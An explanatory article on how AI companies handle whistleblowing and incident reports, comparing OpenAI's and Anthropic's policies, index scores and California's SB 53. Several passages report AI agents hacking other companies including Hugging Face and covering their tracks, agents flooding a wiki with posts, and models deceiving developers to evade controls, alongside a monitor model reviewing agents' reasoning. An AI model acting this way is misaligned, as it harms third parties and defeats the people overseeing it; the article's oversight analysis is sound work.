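# Whistleblowing and internal incident reports at AI companies: how concerns are handled, recorded, escalated and protected

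## What counts as a concern, a report, a case and an incident

Whistleblowing is the reporting of wrongdoing or danger by an organisation's current or former workers. They may report internally, to a manager or compliance office, or externally, to a regulator or the press. Staff at AI companies have used these routes to report unsafe models, broken safety promises, misconduct, and harm to users or colleagues. Company policies govern much of what happens to these reports, and recent laws govern the rest.

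Companies, lawyers and journalists use the words "concern", "report", "case" and "incident" loosely. The distinctions matter because most of them mark a point at which someone takes on a duty to answer, decide or write something down. An invented example shows them in order.

### From a concern to a closed case

Suppose an AI company has promised, in a published safety policy, to test every new model for its ability to help with cyberattacks before releasing it. Two weeks after a launch, a researcher on another team learns that nobody ran the test. She now has a *concern*, meaning anything a worker thinks is unsafe, unlawful or harmful, whether or not they tell anyone. It becomes a *report* when she submits it through a channel that obliges the company to respond, under its own policy or under the law. One such channel is a *hotline*, often run by an outside firm, which accepts anonymous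 messages and lets the company reply to them.

The boundary between a concern and a report can blur. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lists managers among the channels for reporting misconduct, but for worries about AI safety the company prefers "normal business channels" such as research and launch discussions, with its compliance team and hotline as additional routes. The same remark to the same manager could therefore be a report or ordinary work discussion.

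*Whistleblowing management systems* (2021), a set of voluntary guidelines from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines wrongdoing as any act or omission that can cause harm, including a breach of the organisation's own policies. Leaving out a promised test is an omission, so it qualifies even if the model later proves harmless. The researcher can be mistaken, as long as her belief is reasonable, meaning that another person in her position would share it. Reporting on that basis makes her a *whistleblower*, although she has spoken to nobody outside the company.

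When the report arrives, the company opens a *case*, which is a record with a handler, a status and eventually a closing entry. The first decision on the report is *triage*, which determines whether anyone investigates, who does so and under which procedure. ISO suggests weighing the likelihood and severity of the harm at this stage, and taking preliminary measures where necessary. Here, a sensible measure would be to preserve the launch records before anyone alters them.

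Suppose an investigator reads those records, interviews the launch team and confirms that the test never ran. The report is then *substantiated*, meaning that an investigation has found evidence to support it. The finding does not establish whether the model is dangerous or whether anyone deserves blame. The launch manager may have misread a checklist, for example.

The company next decides on a *disciplinary outcome*, which may be a warning, a dismissal or no measure at all. NAVEX, which sells hotlines and case-management software, found that 24.5% of substantiated reports at organisations based in the Asia-Pacific region ended in "No Action" in 2025, as did 18.0% at those in South America. These figures cover organisations generally, not AI companies specifically. A case is *closed without outcome* if it ends with no finding, no action, or a result that neither the reporter nor a later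 reader can discover.

At any point, someone may *escalate* the report, which means passing it to a person with more authority. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes its commitments on catastrophic risk in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which it revises often. The current version (2026) requires the company to promptly notify its board of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk. The researcher can also escalate by going to a regulator.

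Three months later she receives a poor performance review and loses her place on a project. This is *retaliation* if the company did it because she raised the concern or helped the investigation. OpenAI's definition covers subtle treatment, such as a pattern of isolating someone, but excludes "honest feedback or performance management". ISO's definition also covers failing to take reasonable care to protect the reporter from harm, but excludes action over a whistleblower's own unrelated wrongdoing. The review looks the same whether it is retaliation or ordinary management, and the company holds most of the evidence about why she received it.

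### Two sets of records

Companies usually keep at least two sets of records. Personnel and compliance teams hold the cases, which concern what people did, and restrict access to those who need to know. Engineers and security staff hold *incident records*, which are entries in a technical or security log about something that went wrong with a model or system. The reporting channels are often separate too. At Anthropic, for example, outsiders can report security flaws through a disclosure form or a bug bounty programme, which pays people for finding vulnerabilities. Users can report safety problems by email, and staff can make reports under a whistleblowing policy.

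Engineers may not log the skipped test as an incident, because nothing crashed and no intruder got in, and the personnel team may not treat it as a complaint, because nobody bullied a colleague or stole anything. Even a company with a channel for each kind of problem has to decide which kind this is. OpenAI classes intentional violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct, which can lead to an investigation, findings and discipline. It lists noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, its published rules for managing severe risks, as an example of an AI safety concern. The compliance team and technical experts review such concerns to check whether the right people are making decisions with enough information, and OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. The researcher's report may therefore reach an investigator only if somebody skipped the test on purpose, which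 nobody can establish without an investigation.

The split is reasonable because most arguments about model safety depend on technical judgement, and colleagues who expect a misconduct inquiry each time they disagree will argue less openly. The split works less well for matters that are partly judgement and partly a broken rule.

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports insiders at AI companies, noted that Anthropic's published reporting policy covered only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Separate policies, which Anthropic had not made public at the time, covered other violations of law and other misconduct. A skipped test would fit the published policy if the Responsible Scaling Policy required the test. But if the researcher also reported that a manager had threatened the engineer who first asked about the test, her account might become two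 cases, handled by different people under different procedures.

California has built a similar division into law. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, developers send "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, while certain employees may take their reports to the Attorney General. Each office will produce its own anonymised yearly summary from January 2027. The listed incidents are:

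- theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (the numbers that training sets, which determine how it behaves) that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

A skipped test matches none of them. But a large developer breaks the same law if it fails to follow its own published safety framework. If the test was part of that framework, then on a plain reading even an accidental omission would move back into OpenAI's misconduct category, which includes violations of law. Whoever handles triage would have to notice this.

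### Whose safety, and whose welfare

"Safety" in these documents can mean the safety of the public, users or staff, depending on the rule. OpenAI's definition of an AI safety concern covers harm to customers, third parties and society, while OpenAI classes workplace health and safety risks as misconduct. California's threshold for catastrophic risk is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than one billion dollars of property damage. A chatbot that encourages one user to harm himself would be a safety concern at OpenAI but would fall far below California's threshold.

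Harm to staff also requires a distinction between whistleblowing and a personal grievance. British law protects a disclosure only if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest. Legal 500's *What The Government's Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform Could Mean For Employers* (2026) explains that this requirement helps separate whistleblowing from complaints about one's own treatment, and that tribunals consider how many people the wrongdoing affects and how serious it is. The two can overlap, as when a manager sidelines a researcher for asking about a model test and she has both a grievance about the manager and a concern about the model.

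Some companies have also considered whether AI systems have interests that people could harm, a topic usually called model welfare. Anthropic began a research programme on it in 2025. A worker who thinks a company is mistreating a model has a concern in the broad sense, but that concern fits existing definitions poorly. OpenAI's definition mentions customers, third parties and society, though the company also invites reports of unlisted kinds of misconduct.

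### Why insiders matter, and what companies fear

Insiders in most industries see trouble first, but in AI they may be the only ones who see it. An outside tester can buy access to a released model and probe it, while nobody outside can probe a model that only staff use. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), the companies that build the most capable models already use them internally, sometimes long before release, and may have strong commercial reasons never to release future ones. One obvious use for such a model is research on its successors. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) covers the risk that people inside a company could misuse a powerful internal system without external oversight.

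In a real example from the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own for long periods, hacked into other companies, including the software firm Hugging Face, and tried to cover their tracks. By October OpenAI was reviewing its agents' activities and notifying the affected organisations, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported.

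In the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued that AI companies hold a great deal of private information about risk but have only weak obligations to share it. They wrote that, without effective government oversight, staff are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. They also argued that the usual legal protections help little, because these focus on illegal activity and many of the risks involve nothing illegal.

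The point about weak obligations has since lost some force, because large developers must now send California regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. OpenAI also let two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records of the Hugging Face hack. But regulators and outside reviewers still work largely from what a company hands over. If a summary leaves out a skipped test, someone inside the company has to point it out.

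The companies' main objection concerns trade secrets. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), the worry is legitimate because companies invest heavily in how they build and evaluate their models, and forced disclosure could pass that knowledge to competitors through transparency laws or security breaches. The Information reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and others had lobbied on this ground against laws containing whistleblower protections, although Anthropic openly supported SB 53. OpenAI (2026) also cites national security, and forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures.

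This objection applies much more to disclosure to outsiders than to reports to a compliance office, which reveal nothing to competitors. The signatories of the 2024 letter conceded much of it. They accepted that staff should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and should first use an anonymous process for reaching the board, regulators and an independent body, once an adequate one exists. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly says that a clear process for reporting safely can both support accountability and protect trade secrets.

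Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that executives also fear their companies will become unmanageable. This fear is harder to answer because it applies inside the company too. The skipped test is an easy example because the company made a written promise and the test either ran or did not. It is harder to decide what counts as a concern when the test ran and two competent people disagree about what the result means. OpenAI tells its staff that disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong, provided that the decision rested on good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. That is reasonable, but a company could use the same words to dismiss a real warning. Ignoring warnings is also risky for management. Transformer's reporter, who has worked with many whistleblowers, observed that almost all of them tried an official channel and failed before they approached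 the press or legislators.

### A short history

OpenAI introduced its anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, in April 2024. A month later it faced a public row over requiring departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid criticism of the company, to keep their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, had refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). Press coverage led the company to back down. The open letter followed in June. In July insiders complained that OpenAI's confidentiality terms appeared to require permission before staff could go to regulators, which OpenAI denied. In October 2024 the company released its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024), the first such policy that a major AI company had made public. In September 2025 California's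 governor signed SB 53, the first US state law with whistleblower rules written for AI. Anthropic published its own policy around the end of that year. OpenAI issued a revised policy in January 2026, the same month it dismissed a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch. Around the start of October it dismissed three safety researchers. Both times the company gave reasons unrelated to safety concerns, and the people it dismissed rejected those reasons.

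## How a concern enters the company

OpenAI and Anthropic are the only two of the nine leading AI developers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) that have published the policy their staff use to report concerns. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on their safety practices about twice a year. The two policies differ on who may report, what they may report, whom they may report to, and what a worker has to do before the company must respond.

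### OpenAI: two kinds of concern

The policy that OpenAI (2026) issued on 12 January was still current when the institute closed its evidence in June. It applies to employees, interns, agents (people who act for the company) and contractors supplied by other firms. Under the policy, these contractors should report misconduct to their own employer first, unless it involves an OpenAI employee or is an emergency. The employer then passes on what it thinks appropriate. A contractor whose employer is mishandling OpenAI's data would therefore complain to that employer first.

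Former staff have less protection than current staff under OpenAI's whistleblowing policy. When the Future of Life Institute asked whom the policy protects from retaliation, OpenAI selected current employees, contractors, research partners, suppliers and people who help a whistleblower, but not former employees. It added that only current staff can use some channels, such as a personnel representative. An appendix for the European Union extends the policy's protections to former employees and job applicants where the law requires it, so a researcher who resigned in Dublin could have more protection under the policy than one who resigned in San Francisco.

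OpenAI's policy sets different reporting thresholds for "Misconduct" and "AI Safety Concerns". Staff should report possible misconduct, such as fraud or misuse of customer data, even if they are unsure it qualifies. The threshold is higher for safety concerns, which OpenAI asks staff to raise under the policy when discussion and collaboration are not resolving them.

The difference also appears in OpenAI's definition of good faith, which a reporter must meet to be protected from retaliation. A person who reports misconduct must reasonably believe that it may have occurred, while a person who reports a safety concern must reasonably believe that it "needs to be further addressed". The second test depends partly on how the company has already handled the concern. A manager could argue that a risk needed no further attention because a launch meeting had considered and settled it. The wording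 probably stops few reports, since OpenAI tells staff that they can take a safety concern to its compliance team or hotline at any time, but it could matter more in a later dispute about whether the reporter was protected.

Staff can report misconduct to their manager, the compliance team, human resources, the legal department, security investigators or the Integrity Line. Some countries also have a grievance committee. Managers who hear a concern must promptly pass it on through the proper route, so telling one manager is enough to start the process.

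OpenAI also told the institute that staff can report to a board member or board committee. The published list of channels does not include the board, although the company may notify the board's Audit Committee of serious allegations. An employee with a complaint about the chief executive would have to learn outside the policy that they could take it to the board.

Transformer criticised OpenAI's earlier arrangement because the channels ran through the legal team, which would also defend the company if the complaint became a lawsuit. The 2026 policy puts the compliance team in charge of the hotline and requires a check for conflicts of interest before anyone takes on a misconduct report. This is an improvement, but the people who receive reports still work for the company's management. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute scored OpenAI 3 out of 10 on whether reports go to an independent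 recipient, compared with 5 for Anthropic and 8 for Google.

### Anthropic: a channel for one set of commitments

Anthropic's published reporting policy covers only concerns about its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index listed none of the company's other reporting policies as public. Outsiders can therefore read how Anthropic receives a complaint about a missed safety commitment, but not one about fraud or harassment.

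Because the channel is tied to the RSP, its scope also changes whenever the company revises that document. The institute's reviewers criticised several companies for weakening earlier pledges to pause development, and urged Anthropic to reverse the change it made in version 3.0 of the RSP. Once a company withdraws a commitment, a worker who thinks it should still apply has no breach to report. Anthropic last revised the reporting policy in February 2026 and has since updated the RSP to version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July.

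Anthropic describes three main channels for staff with safety concerns: an anonymous line for reporting suspected violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), an emergency alerting system for incidents involving potentially harmful uses of its services, and a general forum where staff can share concerns and suggest safety improvements.

Anthropic's reporting policy does not count an informal conversation as a "report", and does not require an investigation until somebody formally submits the concern. If the researcher who discovered the skipped cyberattack test only mentioned it to her manager over lunch, the policy would not require an investigation. At OpenAI, the manager would have a duty to pass on anything that needed escalation.

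There is a good case for Anthropic's rule, because it lets staff ask an awkward question without starting an inquiry into a colleague and gives each case a clear starting date. But it can hurt people who believe that telling someone senior was enough. Months later, they may learn that the company never opened a case. If they have lost their place on a project in the meantime, they may have no dated record that they raised a concern.

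A person who raises a concern may be in a better legal position than her paperwork suggests. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) notes that Anthropic believes the law protects people from retaliation for raising concerns internally about noncompliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), though AIWI could not tell which law Anthropic meant.

Reports of alleged breaches of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the company's president if they concern that officer. The officer oversees compliance with the policy and so understands it in detail, which matters for technical complaints, but may also have approved the decision in question.

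Anthropic wrote the policy for employees and board members, though AIWI thinks research partners and organisations that evaluate Anthropic's models can probably use it too. Reports from outside evaluators would be useful because they may be the first to notice that a test did not happen as described.

### What anonymity protects

OpenAI's Integrity Line accepts anonymous reports by voice or in writing. OpenAI says it cannot access the metadata that would reveal the sender. Its compliance team can send questions through the line or propose a meeting, and the reporter decides whether to reply. Anthropic uses a reporting tool from NAVEX. Judging by the web addresses, Meta's Integrity Line appears to run on the same outside service as OpenAI's.

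California's SB 53 requires the developers it covers to give certain employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. A company that already had a hotline may have needed few changes to comply.

Anonymous reporting tools hide who sent a report, but they cannot stop its details from identifying the sender. If only four people knew that a test never ran, a detailed report narrows the possible senders to those four. The problem is worse in small technical teams. A vaguer report protects the sender better, but OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a misconduct report that is too vague.

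Local rules also limit anonymity. OpenAI may need to confirm the identity of someone in South Korea who reports workplace or sexual harassment. In the United Arab Emirates, the law may require it to disclose a reporter's identity to the authorities during an official investigation. In the European Union, OpenAI promises not to reveal a reporter's identity beyond authorised staff without explicit consent, unless the law requires it.

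Some workers also worry about being noticed before they report anything. In AIWI's interviews with current and former staff and contractors, at least one former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken part in training on internal whistleblowing. Another person felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. *AI Companies*, the page for AIWI's campaign on published policies, reports that a large share of those interviewed did not know or understand their company's system, but gives no count. People who agree to talk to a whistleblowing charity may also be more distrustful than their colleagues. Still, a public policy would help anyone afraid to ask for a copy.

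### Companies that publish less

Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Google's public Code of Conduct lists reporting channels for employees and the extended workforce and prohibits retaliation. In 2025 the company told the Future of Life Institute that it did have a public policy, citing the code, and that several internal policies also covered whistleblowing. The institute did not accept the code as a substitute.

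In the same survey, Google DeepMind said its rules covered breaches of its public safety framework, pressure to compromise safety standards, and misleading statements to regulators or the public. It also said the rules protected former employees and suppliers. Outsiders cannot check these answers against the text of the rules.

Meta's Whistleblower and Complaint Policy is available to the people it covers but, unlike its harassment policy, is not public. Meta told the Future of Life Institute in 2026 that it was developing a further procedure for reports of noncompliance with its Advanced AI Scaling Framework and of catastrophic danger to the public. Staff would be able to report anonymously, and all reports would ultimately reach an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Complaints about AI would therefore go to senior people responsible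 for AI, as they do at Anthropic.

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, gave its reason for keeping its policy private in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025): the policy applies only to xAI employees. That explains why the company has no duty to inform others, but not why disclosure would do any harm. In a later answer, xAI described the narrowest scope of any company that responded on the point, covering only violations of law. A worker there who saw the company break its own safety framework without breaking a law would fall outside it. Staff could report to a manager, the legal department, human resources or a public authority. The policy allowed anonymous reports but did not specify any technical protection for the reporter's identity. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026, and xAI did not answer the institute's survey that spring.

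The institute found no public whistleblowing policy at the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Z.ai, and Z.ai skipped the survey's questions on the subject. Alibaba's Code of Ethics prohibits retaliation and directs reports of legal or policy violations to a compliance officer, but the whistleblower rules it refers to are not public. The French developer Mistral says it has a formal policy and an anonymous channel where users can report problems or suspected fraud. A company without a public policy may still have an internal channel, but a worker deciding whether to join cannot tell.

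The institute cites Microsoft, along with Volkswagen and Siemens, as a large company that is relatively open about its whistleblowing system and publishes annual statistics on it. Microsoft is not among the nine companies the institute grades.

### The campaign for published policies

AIWI launched its Publish Your Policies campaign in July 2025, with more than 35 signatories who included former AI company staff, lawyers and academics. It ranks openness at three levels:

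- **Level 0:** the company says that it has a policy, prohibits retaliation in general terms and provides a contact address.
- **Level 1:** the policy itself is public, including who and what it covers, the channels, the investigation procedure and the protections.
- **Level 2:** the company also publishes evidence of how the system works, such as the number of reports, their outcomes, complaints of retaliation and how far staff trust the process.

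The levels measure only openness. A company could reach Level 1 with a bad policy, or Level 2 with figures showing that most whistleblowers left soon after reporting.

AIWI argues that publishing a reporting procedure does companies little harm, because the procedure contains no trade secrets. It notes that firms in other industries, including the chip-equipment maker ASML and the brewer Heineken, already publish theirs. A 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases. AI companies have generally objected to legal duties that might expose their technology, but that objection hardly applies to a document that lists phone numbers and deadlines.

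A more serious worry is retaliation against people who use internal channels. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets and pays awards to whistleblowers. About three-quarters of those who received awards in 2021 had first raised the matter internally. People who had first reported internally were also involved in 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC documented. The second figure is high partly because employers rarely retaliate against reports they do not know about. Even so, the National Whistleblower Center, a US non-profit, urges caution about internal channels, and AIWI wants companies to publish evidence that theirs are safe.

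When Anthropic published its policy in December 2025, AIWI called it the first major AI company to do so without pressure from regulators or a scandal. The campaign's influence is hard to isolate because California had passed SB 53 three months earlier and Anthropic had already told the institute that it planned to share more. AIWI and a group of experts had also reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy and sent OpenAI's leadership their findings. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes the revised version as the most comprehensive among companies building the most advanced AI. The Information suggested that OpenAI's publication could pressure other companies. By June 2026, none of the other seven companies in the index had followed.

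No AI developer has reached Level 2 in the campaign's ratings. Anthropic has come closest to promising it. The company has committed to monitoring compliance with its reporting policy and commissioning internal and external reviews, but has not committed to publishing the results.

### How the policies score

The institute also rates the content of the policies. Its staff score 29 items from 0 to 10. The items are based on standards such as the ISO guidelines and the EU's whistleblowing directive, with some added for AI. They fall into five groups: reporting channels, protection of whistleblowers, investigations, management of the system, and provisions specific to AI safety. The overall score is the average of the five group scores. An item gets zero if the institute finds no information about it, so a company can score low because its system is poor or because it keeps the system secret.

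| Company | November 2025 | July 2026 | Main evidence for the 2026 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4.7 | 5.7 | Published policy |
| Google | 4.9 | 5.6 | Survey answers |
| OpenAI | 4.8 | 5.4 | Published policy |
| Meta | 2.2 | 4.7 | Harassment policy and survey answers |
| xAI | 1.0 | 1.0 | Survey answers from 2025 |
| Alibaba | 0.5 | 0.5 | Code of Ethics |
| Mistral | Not assessed | 0.5 | Company statement |
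| DeepSeek | 0 | 0 | None found |
| Z.ai | 0 | 0 | None found |

The Future of Life Institute's November scores predate both Anthropic's publication of its policy and OpenAI's January revision. The institute was then scoring Anthropic largely on its answers to a questionnaire. Once the policy was public, Anthropic's score for accessibility rose from 0 to 10. Its score for protecting people who go to the media after other channels fail dropped from 10 in November to 0 in July. OpenAI's score on the same item fell from 10 to 5 after its revision.

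Google's position in the table warrants caution. Google also received 10 for protecting such disclosures, but the institute based that score on Google's survey answers, which it could not check against a text. AIWI cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that placed Google's whistleblowing system among the bottom three.

The July scores also contain apparent errors. OpenAI's score for anonymous two-way communication fell from 10 in November to 0, although its current policy describes such a system. Restoring the 10 would raise its overall score from 5.4 to 5.6. Google received 10 on each of the four AI-specific items but only 9 for the group, and correcting that would raise its total to about 5.8. Google would then move ahead of Anthropic, with OpenAI still third. The scores support a distinction between companies that disclose a good deal and companies that disclose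 almost nothing, but not a ranking within the first group.

The weakest area is the management of the systems themselves. In July every company scored zero for tracking effectiveness, rules on retaining and deleting records, and independent certification. Only Meta scored above zero for staff training. Some companies probably train their staff and keep records properly, but none has given the institute enough information to confirm it.

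### Harm to users, staff and AI systems

Someone at OpenAI who believes a product is harming its users has a clear way to report it, because the company's list of safety concerns includes harmful or biased outputs, privacy violations and weak protection against known misuse. At Anthropic, the anonymous safety line is a poor fit for such a concern because the RSP deals with catastrophic risk. The emergency system would suit an urgent case of misuse and the concern-sharing forum a less urgent one, but Anthropic does not describe either as anonymous. Harm to a single user may also violate a law or another company policy, in which case one of Anthropic's unpublished policies should apply.

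At OpenAI, complaints about the treatment of staff follow the ordinary misconduct route, which covers bullying, harassment, discrimination and unsafe working conditions. Interpersonal problems qualify only if they raise a policy or legal issue. In India, an internal committee set up under national law handles sexual harassment complaints, and staff can also take them to a local government committee. Meta's public harassment policy and hotline give its staff a visible route for such complaints, so outsiders know more about how Meta handles harassment than how it handles AI risk.

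Neither published policy mentions a dedicated route for concerns about the welfare of AI systems. An OpenAI employee who thought a model was being mistreated could report it as a kind of misconduct that the policy does not list, but would have to identify a law or policy that the treatment might break. An Anthropic employee could raise the matter in the general forum.

OpenAI's policy covers people who work for or provide services to the company, and Anthropic's is written for employees and directors, so neither treats an AI model as a possible reporter. Anthropic's constitution sets out the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, the January 2026 version describes Claude's moral status as deeply uncertain and allows Claude to refuse morally abhorrent instructions, even from Anthropic. A refusal may alert the person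 giving the instruction, but it does not by itself open a case or oblige anyone to reply.

OpenAI uses one of its most capable models to read the full record of its internal coding agents' work, including their reasoning, and to alert staff to actions that may go against a user's intentions or company rules. An alert can reveal a problem that no employee has noticed, but a person still has to decide whether it belongs in an incident log, a misconduct case or neither.

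## Triage and investigation

OpenAI has to classify each report it receives as either misconduct or an AI safety concern. Under its current policy, only the misconduct track includes an investigation into whether anyone broke a rule. Anthropic's published policy covers only suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and has one procedure for them. The researcher who discovered the skipped cyberattack test could therefore get three different responses, depending on where she works and, at OpenAI, on how the company classifies her report.

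### Misconduct at OpenAI

OpenAI describes seven steps for a report of misconduct:

1. The company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days.
2. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the report to a team. If there is a credible allegation that someone broke the law or company policy, an investigation team takes the lead, typically from compliance, employee relations, security or security legal.
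3. The investigator gathers documents and interviews the people involved.
4. The investigator, or another appropriate team, tries to determine whether a violation occurred.
5. The investigator discusses the findings with human resources and others who need to know, then reports to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline.
6. The company tells the reporter when it has resolved the matter. Barring extenuating circumstances, it also gives an update within 30 days of the original report.
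7. For some kinds of case, including retaliation, discrimination and harassment, it may contact the reporter again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

The 30-day limit applies to the update, so an investigation can run longer without breaching the policy. OpenAI does not state who decides whether an allegation is credible, or how strong the evidence must be for a finding. It also does not promise to give the person under investigation anything in writing. In autumn 2026 its security team examined the phones of three safety researchers it suspected of leaking, and the company dismissed them a week later. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the three say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. OpenAI says an internal investigation found that they had broken clear policies on sensitive information.

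Even so, the 2026 procedure is much more specific than the one it replaced. In October 2024 OpenAI promised a fair, accurate and timely process but set no deadlines, and gave feedback case by case. It referred complaints about "business or policy decisions", including product launches, to the teams responsible for them, so a researcher's objection to a launch could have gone to the people who had approved it.

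### Safety concerns at OpenAI

At OpenAI, the compliance team and technical experts review safety concerns instead of opening a formal investigation. If they find that the right people made or are making the decision with enough information, the team may conclude that the matter is a business or policy decision and take it no further. Otherwise the team can escalate the concern to senior leaders, the internal Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI warns that the result may not satisfy everyone who raises a concern. This part of the policy does not include the deadlines set for misconduct reports, but the compliance team promises to tell anonymous reporters when its review has ended.

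The 2026 revision also changed which reports follow this track. In 2024 OpenAI's examples of misconduct included violations of company policies on the safe development, testing or use of AI, whether or not they were intentional. The current version lists breaches of the law and *intentional* breaches of company policy. Forgetting a test that company policy required would have fitted the old description of misconduct, but it is now a safety concern unless it also broke the law.

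OpenAI's third procedure is the incident response plan described in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, under which staff assess a possible AI safety incident, rate its severity, and investigate its root cause, scope and impact. Employees can raise these alerts, which can also come from automated monitoring, users and the press. In September 2026 the company added a process for any employee to flag a suspected incident to its safety and alignment teams. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, which relays reporting by Axios, the teams sort these incidents into three tracks. OpenAI publicly discloses the simplest within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, while complex ones can take longer.

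An employee who reports that a model misbehaved can lead the company to search for the root cause and, within weeks, disclose the problem publicly. If the report is about a colleague accidentally leaving out a safety test, the employee can expect a review of how the company made its decision.

The way an incident is classified also affects how it is handled. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. OpenAI treated this as misalignment, meaning a model had acted against its developer's intentions, and considered it similar to cases it had already shared. The hack of Hugging Face instead went through a conventional security response, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

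### Anthropic's route

Anthropic's compliance team manages reports of breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The Responsible Scaling Officer investigates them by default, but another senior leader takes over if the report is about the officer. In December 2025, the AI Whistleblower Initiative identified the officer as Jared Kaplan.

This procedure helps the researcher because a formal report of noncompliance goes to an investigator even if she can't show that anyone acted deliberately. Its weakness is the rule for replacing the officer. If a report says that a launch team skipped a test, the officer is not its subject, but he may have relied on that team's work when approving the release and so have a stake in the result. The case manager could spot the conflict, but the compliance team would need enough standing to ask a senior executive to step aside.

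In February 2026, Anthropic adopted a revision that widened its reporting channels and let employees make informal inquiries about possible violations. It published the revision on 24 March and announced it in its log of updates to the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). A researcher who notices a missing test can now ask whether the RSP requires it before she accuses anyone of leaving it out. This is useful because the company had just rewritten the entire RSP. However, an informal answer could also settle the question before anyone has opened a case.

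Anthropic has found breaches of its own policy before. In October 2024 it reported that its latest round of safety evaluations had finished three days after the three-month deadline. Some evaluations also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step before answering. One set was not explicitly designed to show the safety margin the policy called for. Anthropic judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk. It said the delay had improved the late evaluations, and it extended the interval to six months.

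These findings came from a general review, and Anthropic does not mention any employee report. They still show that a company can find that it missed a requirement and say so publicly, without blaming anyone. Anthropic's judgement that the risk was minimal is harder to accept at face value, because the company was assessing its own mistake.

### The skipped test, day by day

Suppose the model launched on Monday 1 June 2026, and the researcher reports the missing test in writing, under her own name, on Monday 15 June. Suppose also that each company's policy required the test, and that whoever handles the report finishes on 14 August.

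| Date | OpenAI, as misconduct | OpenAI, as a safety concern | Anthropic, as an RSP breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 15 June | Conflict check, then an investigator gathers facts | Compliance team consults technical experts | Compliance team manages the case and the RSO investigates |
| 17 June | Acknowledgement due | No deadline | No deadline known |
| 15 July | Update due | No deadline | No deadline known |
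| 14 August | Finding on whether anyone broke a rule; investigator and manager agree on the outcome | Conclusion on whether the right people decided with enough information | Finding on whether the company breached the RSP; prompt notice to the board if the report is substantiated and the safety risk is material |
| 13 to 28 September | Possible follow-up, for some kinds of case | None promised | None known |

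The Anthropic column is less certain than the others because AIWI's summary of the policy's main terms mentions no deadlines. In late 2025, while the policy was still private, Anthropic left a survey question about deadlines blank, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). On the same question, Google DeepMind chose the most generous answer: acknowledgement within seven days, an update within 30, a final outcome within 90, and a right to go to senior leaders or regulators if the company misses these dates. OpenAI's policy gives the reporter no remedy if a deadline passes.

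OpenAI does not explain who chooses between its two tracks, or whether the researcher can object to the choice. Nor does it say what happens if technical experts reviewing a safety concern find signs that somebody skipped the test on purpose. Presumably the compliance team would open a misconduct case, since it oversees both tracks, but by then the launch team would probably know about the questions. The policy treats destroying records under a legal hold as misconduct, but it includes no step for imposing a hold when a report comes in.

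The last row of the table matters most to the researcher. In the example, she gets a poor performance review on about 15 September, three months after her report. OpenAI may check on people during that period if they reported harassment or retaliation, but the kinds of case it names don't include a missing test. She would probably have to report the retaliation herself and start a new case, a month after the first one closed.

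### AIWI's assessment of the revised policy

The experts who reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy with AIWI included Wim Vandekerckhove, who convened the group behind the ISO guidelines, and an employment lawyer in San Francisco. On 27 January 2026, two weeks after the new policy appeared, AIWI judged that OpenAI had "significantly or partially" addressed 8 of AIWI's 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. Those three critical recommendations covered a dedicated compliance function, a separate category for AI safety, and deadlines for communicating with reporters.

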